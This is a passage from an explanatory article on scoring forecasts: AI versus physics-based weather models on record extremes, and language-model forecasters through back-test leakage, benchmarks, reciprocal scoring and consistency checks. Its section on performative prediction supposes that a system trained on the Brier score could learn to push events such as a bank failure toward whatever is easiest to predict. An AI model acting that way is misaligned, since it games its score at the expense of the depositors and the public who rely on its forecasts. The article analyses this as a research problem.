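| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
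| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly predicted the most heat records, but it also forecast about 50% more of them than occurred. False alarms account for 86% of its threshold-weighted error for heat.

Overprediction can't explain HRES's results for cold and wind records, because HRES predicted about the right number of them. It correctly predicted 51% of the cold records and 38% of the wind records, compared with 35% and 10% for Aurora, the best AI model. HRES therefore had some ability to predict when and where these records would occur.

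The outcome-weighted score ignores false alarms. The threshold-weighted score still gives its best expected value to a forecast of the mean, which suits models trained on squared error, and it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A hospital that would suffer more from an unexpected heatwave than from a needless warning would want misses penalised more heavily. Biegert and colleagues leave open whether any score is suitable for single-valued forecasts of extremes.

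### Muted forecasts can still be informative

Suppose the record is 38 degrees, and a model predicts 36 whenever the temperature will reach 40 and 30 whenever it won't. The model never predicts a record, but a forecaster who knew this pattern could use it to issue perfect warnings. The model's predictions contain all the necessary information and are only miscalibrated.

To separate miscalibration from information, Biegert and colleagues replaced each forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts, while ensuring that a higher forecast never got a lower replacement. Miscalibration is measured by how much this correction improves the threshold-weighted score, and information by how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the average. The total score is uncertainty plus miscalibration minus information, as in the three-part split of the Brier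 score.

All four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather's containing the least. Most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES. But under this score, a forecast is calibrated only if it matches the mean outcome, at least when that mean is beyond the record. HRES isn't designed to predict a mean, so part of its measured miscalibration comes from the score being a poor fit for it.

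*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* takes the correction further, using a method from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025). It turns each single-value forecast into a probability distribution, based on what followed similar forecasts, and scores the part of the distribution beyond the record. For 2020, with ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast scored better than HRES at every lead time for every kind of monthly record, including wind and rain. When Biegert and colleagues applied the method to 2022, on a finer grid and with ECMWF's analysis as the reference, HRES was best at the shortest lead times but not consistently best at longer ones.

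These scores show what each model could achieve with an ideal correction, because the method learns the correction from the same outcomes it is scored on. In a stricter test on HRES and Pangu-Weather, the researchers learned the correction from 2018–2019 data and applied it to 2020. The ranking largely held for the top 1% of values, but the gap between the scores with the ideal correction and those with the earlier years' correction generally widened at more extreme thresholds. This is a problem in practice because forecasters have few past records from which to learn a correction.

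Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Besides measuring errors on record days, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down by varying amounts and counted the misses and false alarms after each shift. For any share of records caught, HRES had fewer false alarms than the AI models. The forecaster's dilemma can't explain this result, because the test counts false alarms and the shifts would offset much of the muting.

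The choice of reference might explain HRES's advantage. In the main analysis, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, varying only the reference. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against ECMWF's analysis. The comparison of hits and false alarms also became less consistent. On record winds, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

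### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble doesn't have to choose between 31 and 40, because it can give a 10% chance of 40. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can assess that whole forecast. For every temperature z, it compares F(z), the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, with H(z), which is 1 if the outcome was z or lower and 0 if it wasn't. It then adds up the squared differences:

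CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

If a forecast gives a 10% chance of 40 degrees and a 90% chance of 30 degrees, F is 0.9 between 30 and 40. If the temperature is 40, H is 0 over those ten degrees and the score is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. If it is 30, H is 1 and the score is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Lower scores are better. For a single-valued forecast, the score is the absolute error in degrees.

The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the differences beyond a chosen value, such as the old record. The last column of the table shows this score for a record of 38.

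| Forecast | Hot days | Other days | All days | All days, above 38 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 31 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Always 40 | 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.80 |
| 10% chance of 40, 90% chance of 30 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The honest probabilities score best over all days, with or without the threshold. On hot days alone, always predicting 40 would still score best, so even a proper scoring rule doesn't help if the evaluator selects cases by outcome. The evaluator has to fix the threshold in advance and include the days that didn't reach it.

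Wessel and colleagues scored ensembles this way on forecasts of land temperature in 2022, comparing Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS for temperature in general was 25% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Its Brier score for whether a heat record would be broken was 24% better, and its threshold-weighted CRPS was better by a similar amount. GenCast's Brier score for records was 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's own Brier score for records by 14%.

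Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were also hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics-based member predicted, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, particularly GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it. In Brussels, the AI ensembles at first predicted too much heat.

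These percentages count only the days when a record fell, so they favor ensembles that run hot or have a wide spread. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed just 9–16% of records, but it predicted them about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. The results also depend on the reference data. When forecasts were checked against weather stations, 50–52% of records were above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were above every member of the physics-based one. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records three days ahead was only 10% better against stations, though half a day later, when it was daytime over most land, it was 19% better.

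### Where the improvement on heat comes from

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble. They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps, scaled by how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS for heat was 18–34% better at the record itself and 55–62% better two standard deviations beyond it. Their advantage would probably have shrunk if AI forecasts were generally capped near the old record.

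However, only 28 cases in the year passed the highest threshold, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The study also took its records from ERA5, which most of these AI models were trained to reproduce. The physics-based model has a slightly different climate and may exceed those records too easily, which would account for part of its poor score.

The researchers then separated the cases where a record fell from those where none did. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the heat-record threshold came from cases where no record fell. It assigned less probability to records that didn't happen, which is a useful skill. When records did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and in the 28 most extreme cases it was 18% worse. Selecting those cases brings back the forecaster's dilemma, so these figures don't show that WeatherNext 2 is the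 worse forecaster. But they do mean its better overall score is little evidence of better forecasts on days when heat records fall.

Wessel and colleagues found the opposite on those days. They used a finer grid and took ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and the average forecast of each AI ensemble missed record temperatures by 1.4–2.9 degrees, compared with 2.8–4.1 for the physics-based ensemble. Both studies found that AI ensembles score better on heat records when all days are included.

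### What remains of the original finding

Zhang and colleagues were right about single-valued AI forecasts taken at face value. In the 2022 comparison, a forecaster who issued a warning only when the predicted value passed the old record would have missed at least 70% of heat records and 90% of wind records with any of the three AI models. She could have caught some of these by correcting the forecasts or using an ensemble, but only if she knew that the raw values were too moderate.

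HRES may also deserve more credit than its critics give it. Wessel and colleagues found that its forecasts were warmer than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of heat-record cases. They attribute its small errors on records to the fact that a single run is not pulled towards the mean. But a run that differed from the mean only by chance would be above it about half the time. The HRES forecasts must therefore have contained some extra information about the records or been generally warmer than the ensemble, perhaps because of the model's finer grid.

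There is weaker evidence that the conclusion applies to AI forecasting in general. Zhang and colleagues expected ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data. In slides for a talk in May 2026, they noted that they had tested only single-valued models and were still evaluating ensembles. Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke repeated their suspicion to Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. In a press release from KIT (2026), Zhang's university, Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October results for heat count against their suspicion about ensembles.

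Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have published a separate reply to their critics. The closest thing to one is the October paper in which Zhang and Biegert conclude that HRES's advantage on records appears to be specific to the outcome-weighted score. This is a substantial concession, though they also warn that the threshold-weighted score may unfairly favour AI.

Both ensemble studies cover only 2022, and Wessel and colleagues looked only at heat. One large heatwave can account for thousands of records, which are not independent of each other, just as successive forecasts of one hurricane are not. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to predict than a narrow band of violent wind.

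The results for wind are less favourable to AI. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that three of the four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one at the record threshold, but two of these lost their advantage in longer forecasts of more extreme winds. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* reports a similar weakness in tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's ensemble forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the paper could compare. But it tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

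A local record isn't necessarily new to a model trained on the whole world, either. London had never reached 40 °C before July 2022, but Seville often had. An AI model may have learned about such heat from Spanish summers, much as FourCastNet learned about strong cyclones from another ocean. Good scores on local records therefore don't show how well AI ensembles would forecast heat that no part of the world has yet experienced.

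## Scoring AI forecasts of world events

Language models can give a probability for almost any describable event, such as an election result, a central bank's next decision or the approval of a drug. Like weather forecasts, these forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but the outcomes may take months or years to arrive. Until then, evaluators can't use conservation laws to rule out a bad election forecast, as they can with a bad weather forecast. They therefore score forecasts, usually with the Brier score, and must either wait for outcomes or use events that have already happened.

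### Live tests and back-tests

In a live test, forecasters submit probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, and the organisers lock these and score them after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but a live test can take months or years, and developers may have replaced the model by then.

In a back-test, evaluators ask about past events and try to restrict the system to information from before a chosen date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of asking, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The Office for National Statistics published the answer on 13 August, so anyone testing a model in October could score its forecast immediately. The test is fair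 only if neither the model nor anything it reads contains information from after 1 July.

### How back-tests leak the answer

A model's training data may include the outcome of the event it is asked to forecast. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, but these dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Still, the safest questions are about events after the model's release.

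According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore information from after the forecast date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead tries to estimate how much leaked information has inflated a score. It compares a model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, using the human crowd's forecasts at the time to adjust for differences in difficulty.

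Search results can leak answers too. Search engines can limit results to pages dated before a given day, but a website may update its preview of a match with the result and keep the old date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions and found pages that directly revealed the answer for 41% of them. For DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. In a forecasting experiment, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with pages that leaked heavily. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the leaks made forecasts with almost no predictive value look excellent.

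Even if a search returned only pages written before the cutoff date, the order of the results could leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, pages about American politics ranked high, although the date became associated with American politics only in 2021.

The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose a researcher running a back-test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". A system that knows the back-test is taking place in 2025 can deduce this. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

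Questions written from news reports often hint at their answers, because reporters write mainly about things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even weak classifiers used such hints to answer correctly more than 80% of the yes/no questions in the dataset that included this one.

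### Back-tests with fewer leaks

For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they saved what four search services returned for these questions. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved pages to language models. They also reran the original searches with date filters, and the new results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

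Every model tested on the saved evidence was less accurate than the market. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models. A ranking of systems that each do their own searching may therefore reflect their search tools more than their reasoning.

Wang and colleagues let agents freely search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. A separate language model screens the live pages. It is not shown the question or the answer, so it can't favour pages that point towards the outcome. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 (0.5%) that had passed the screen but seemed to contain information from after the forecast date. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 pages has about a 10% chance of reading at least one such page, though the later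 information may be unrelated to its question.

The researchers tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions. On the 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market. They did better than the models tested by Tao and colleagues, perhaps because they could run their own searches. Tao and colleagues attributed more of their models' largest deficits to a lack of information than to misreading it. But 54 questions are too few to establish that the agents had matched the market, and the writers of some of the 287 questions could see the outcomes.

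### The best systems against the best people

Most claims about AI matching expert forecasters refer to ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from templates applied to data such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half, called "market questions", come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. The published score, the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

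In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, reported that Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 on market questions on 11 August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

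The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and Cassi's system answered different questions. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on each market question from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. The adjustment is sensible, but it assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If traders have become more accurate since then, perhaps by using AI themselves, the comparison understates Cassi's ability.

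Each market question also comes with a market price, which forecasters can copy. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due, though that price was ten days newer than the one they had seen. The superforecasters had the price too, so copying doesn't obviously make the comparison unfair. But it means the market half of ForecastBench mostly measures what a forecaster can add to a human crowd's estimate.

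Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and made few updates, although research has found that teams do better. The company has an interest in the result, but the point is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table combines Metaculus's earlier results with the summer results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

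| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

The teams are now almost level. The best individual humans still seem to have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, though that was down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

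Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. They do seem to equal the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, but the evidence that they do better is still weak, mainly because small differences in forecasting ability take so long to measure.

### Why the evidence builds slowly

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and an evaluator subtracts one's squared error from the other's on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, their average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n. For a true gap of 0.01 in Brier score to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs:

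n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 900

With 900 questions, the measured gap would still fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. She needs about 1,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A tournament with 99 shared questions every four months would take three years to reach even 900, and few developers keep a model in service that long.

The standard deviation is smaller when two forecasters make similar forecasts. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies a value of about 0.065, which is probably this low because the superforecasters had seen a market price before answering. Even with that value, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 170 questions, three times the 57 available.

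These figures assume independent questions, but questions about world events are often linked. If n questions come in groups of m, and the differences within each group have a correlation of r, they provide only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 900 questions are equivalent to about 243 independent ones.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market across 16 races. In Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. Those four races account for about four-fifths of the gap. One national swing towards the Democrats could explain all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The scores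 were also calculated as if the Democrat had won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win there would have widened the gap from 0.015 to 0.022.

Scoring can also reward reckless forecasting when many questions depend on the same event. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that treated one candidate's victory as certain had about an even chance of an excellent score, while a well-calibrated system would get a moderate one. If many systems enter, the top scorer may simply have guessed right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing each system over several separate periods, so that no single event can decide the ranking.

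### Whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions

ForecastBench's questions ask for forecasts from a week to ten years ahead, but those resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026. Long-range forecasting can't easily be tested on past events instead, because testing ten-year forecasts against events up to 2026 would require a model with no training data from after 2016.

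Some skills should carry over from short-range to long-range forecasts, since a forecaster who looks up how often similar events have happened and avoids overconfidence will probably do better at any range. Human forecasts also offer some encouragement. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The overall match could also hide poor calibration on the questions with the longest horizons if these were a small part of the million.

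Other habits work well only at short range, so a short-range record that looks perfect can hide a large long-range error. Metaculus tells its bots, in its standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a three-month question but can be badly wrong over decades. Suppose a certain kind of war has a 2% chance of starting in any three months, and a forecaster believes the chance is 1%. On three-month questions, her error raises her expected Brier score by only 0.0001, and an evaluator would need about 3,100 independent questions to distinguish her from someone who says 2%. Over 20 years, however, her belief implies a 55% chance of war, while the true chance is 80%.

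Skill at one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to others either. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A policymaker needs to know the effect of the victory itself, separate from whatever caused it, which is even harder to forecast. To measure how well AI systems forecast such effects, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows.

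Forecasters have been notably bad at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and by November it had solved one. That miss alone could be bad luck, but according to Alexander, these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests a shared bias.

A good record on short-range forecasts is a reason to prefer one forecaster's view of 2050 to another's, but it doesn't show that the forecaster's probabilities for 2050 are right.

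### Rewarding agreement when there is no outcome

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that nobody can resolve in time to reward the forecaster. Two groups of skilled forecasters work without contact. Each member estimates, for example, the chance that a city's flood defences will fail before 2060, and also predicts the other group's median estimate. The organisers pay each member according to how close her prediction is to the other group's actual median. If she expects that group to be careful and well informed, her best strategy is to think carefully about the flood defences herself, since that should lead her to a similar number.

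The main objection is that both groups may make the same mistake. Let t be the correct probability, s an error that both groups share, and a and b the errors peculiar to each:

(t + s + a) − (t + s + b) = a − b

When two groups are scored on how closely they predict each other's forecasts, an error they share doesn't lower their scores. If both rely on the same flawed engineering survey and answer 2% when the correct figure is 20%, everyone gets a nearly perfect score. A member who has spotted the flaw still does best by predicting 2%, unless she thinks the other group has spotted it too.

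This objection is more serious for AI systems. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, and two copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly even if neither had any information about floods. If people were the reference group instead, a model that assessed the flood defences more accurately than they did would be rewarded for predicting their mistakes.

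### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike hurricanes, people respond to forecasts. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A bank run is one example. Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is below 20%, depositors keep their money in the bank, and its chance of failing is 5%. If the figure is 20% or higher, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance rises to 99%.

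| Published chance | Depositors' response | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave their money in the bank | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | Withdraw it | 99% | 0.0099 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the one that causes the bank to fail gets the better score. The Brier score rewards honesty only when announcing a forecast doesn't affect the chance of the event, but here it does. A system trained to minimise its Brier score would learn to push events towards whatever outcome was easiest to predict, even if nobody intended this.

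Retraining on the results wouldn't expose the problem. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction stable if it remains the best one given the outcomes it produces. Both 5% and 99% are stable here. They showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable prediction if people respond weakly enough to changes in the prediction. But in the bank's case, retraining would confirm whichever forecast came first.

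A useful warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose another bank has a 60% chance of failing, but regulators will rescue it if the published figure is above 50%, which cuts the chance to 2%. A forecaster who publishes 60% saves the bank but has an expected penalty of 0.356, compared with 0.25 for publishing 50% and leaving the bank in danger. No published figure can be accurate, because the chance of failure falls to 2% if the figure is above 50% and stays at 60% otherwise.

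Organisers of a live test can avoid these effects by keeping forecasts secret until the events have happened. But a secret track record can't show how accurate the system will be once people act on its forecasts. Secrecy is also impractical for long-range forecasts, because governments that ask about the climate or economy in 2060 usually want to use the forecasts to change the outcome.

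## Checking answers against each other when no outcome is known

An evaluator can test a forecasting system before any outcome is known by asking it related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that a city's flood defences will fail before 2050 and a 6% chance that they will fail before 2060. At least one answer is wrong, because any failure before 2050 is also a failure before 2060. This kind of check can expose an error, but passing it doesn't show that the answers are right.

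### Testing software without knowing the right output

Software engineers have long had to test programs without knowing the correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If the network is large, a tester can't easily confirm that a reported route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so she can run the program in both directions and compare the results. She can also pick a stop along the reported route and check that the shortest distances from A to the stop and from the stop to B add up to the length of the whole route.

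Metamorphic testing means creating new test cases from old ones and checking that the outputs are related as they should be. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lists compilers, encryption programs and self-driving systems among its uses. Researchers have also applied it to ocean models. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) explains that the method is appealing because it is usually easier to predict how a program's outputs should relate to each other than to work out what each one should be.

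Checking the reverse trip exposes a fault only if the fault affects the two directions differently. A program that counted every road twice would report double the correct distance both ways, and the distances for parts of a trip would still add up to the total. Software that passes every such test may still contain faults (*Bug or not Bug?*, 2023).

### Chess positions, sports records and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people can't easily grade. Its clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. People can see that Leela wins, but no human can reliably tell whether it has assessed a particular position correctly.

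Leela scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. Under the rules of chess, some pairs of positions should have the same score. Exchanging the White and Black set-ups should not change the score. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either, provided there are no pawns (which move in only one direction) and no castling. If a player has only one legal move, that player's score should be the same before and after it. The score should also stay about the same after the move Leela recommends.

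| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

These failures are rare but serious, since a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but once that move was on the board, Leela put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate. The rotation failures matter less in real games, because the researchers generated those positions at random and positions without pawns rarely occur in play.

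The failure rate also depends on how the tester looks for failures. Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that have produced the largest inconsistencies so far. With Leela at a stronger setting, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions but in 0.2–0.5% of those from three guided searches. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A tester who samples at random may therefore find almost nothing wrong with a strong system that still makes large errors.

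The researchers also tested two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For a question and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | What consistency requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
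|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The predicted 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

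When the researchers repeated the paraphrase test, randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model did no better on the paraphrase or Bayes' rule tests.

The third application was legal judgement, where the right answer may be impossible to observe. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime on bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

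They also tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction. But when the researchers used the model's internals to find the fact it weighted most heavily and reworded that one, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped. A prediction that changes with the wording is clearly an error, but passing these tests doesn't show that a model is accurate, since one that refused bail to everyone would pass the bail test perfectly.

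### Betting against a forecaster

These tests used a different scale for each kind of contradiction, so their results are hard to compare or combine. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) instead measure every contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader could sell it a contract on each party for 60 cents that pays one dollar if that party wins. She would take in $1.20 and pay out at most $1.00, because only one party can win, so she would make at least 20 cents.

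Suppose a system gives each of two parties a 40% chance of winning an election. A trader who could buy contracts at those odds, each paying $1 if its party wins, would spend 80 cents on both. She would be guaranteed a profit only if one of the two parties must win. If a third party has a 20% chance, the forecasts are consistent. Evaluators therefore have to make sure that the questions are related in the way a check assumes.

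The metric in the paper uses prices that move as the trader bets. If she moves the probability of an event from F to p, she earns ln(p / F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p) / (1 − F)) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score is the largest total profit she can guarantee whatever the outcome.

Say one of the two 60% parties must win. The trader moves both probabilities to 50%. She then loses 0.182 on the party that wins, since ln(0.5 / 0.6) = −0.182, and gains ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.223 on the one that loses. Her guaranteed profit is 0.041. In general, if a system gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the score is:

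score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The score is zero when a and b add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.010, while answers of 89% and 1% score 0.057. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the second pair scores higher because the metric is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use fixed prices and limit the total value of the contracts to one dollar. The guaranteed profit then equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent set, where distance means the largest change to any one probability. The correct probabilities are consistent, so at least one stated probability must be wrong by at least that much.

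In the election example, selling a contract on each party that pays 50 cents if that party wins brings in 60 cents and costs at most 50. The guaranteed profit is 10 cents, so at least one of the two probabilities must be at least 10 percentage points too high. The profit is only a minimum for the largest error, so the errors could still be of any size when no guaranteed profit is available.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

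Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy in eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 based on news articles, all resolved by September 2024. They built related questions for ten consistency checks and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. The table shows some of the correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that inaccuracy rose in exact proportion to inconsistency.

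| Check | What consistency requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same answer to a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

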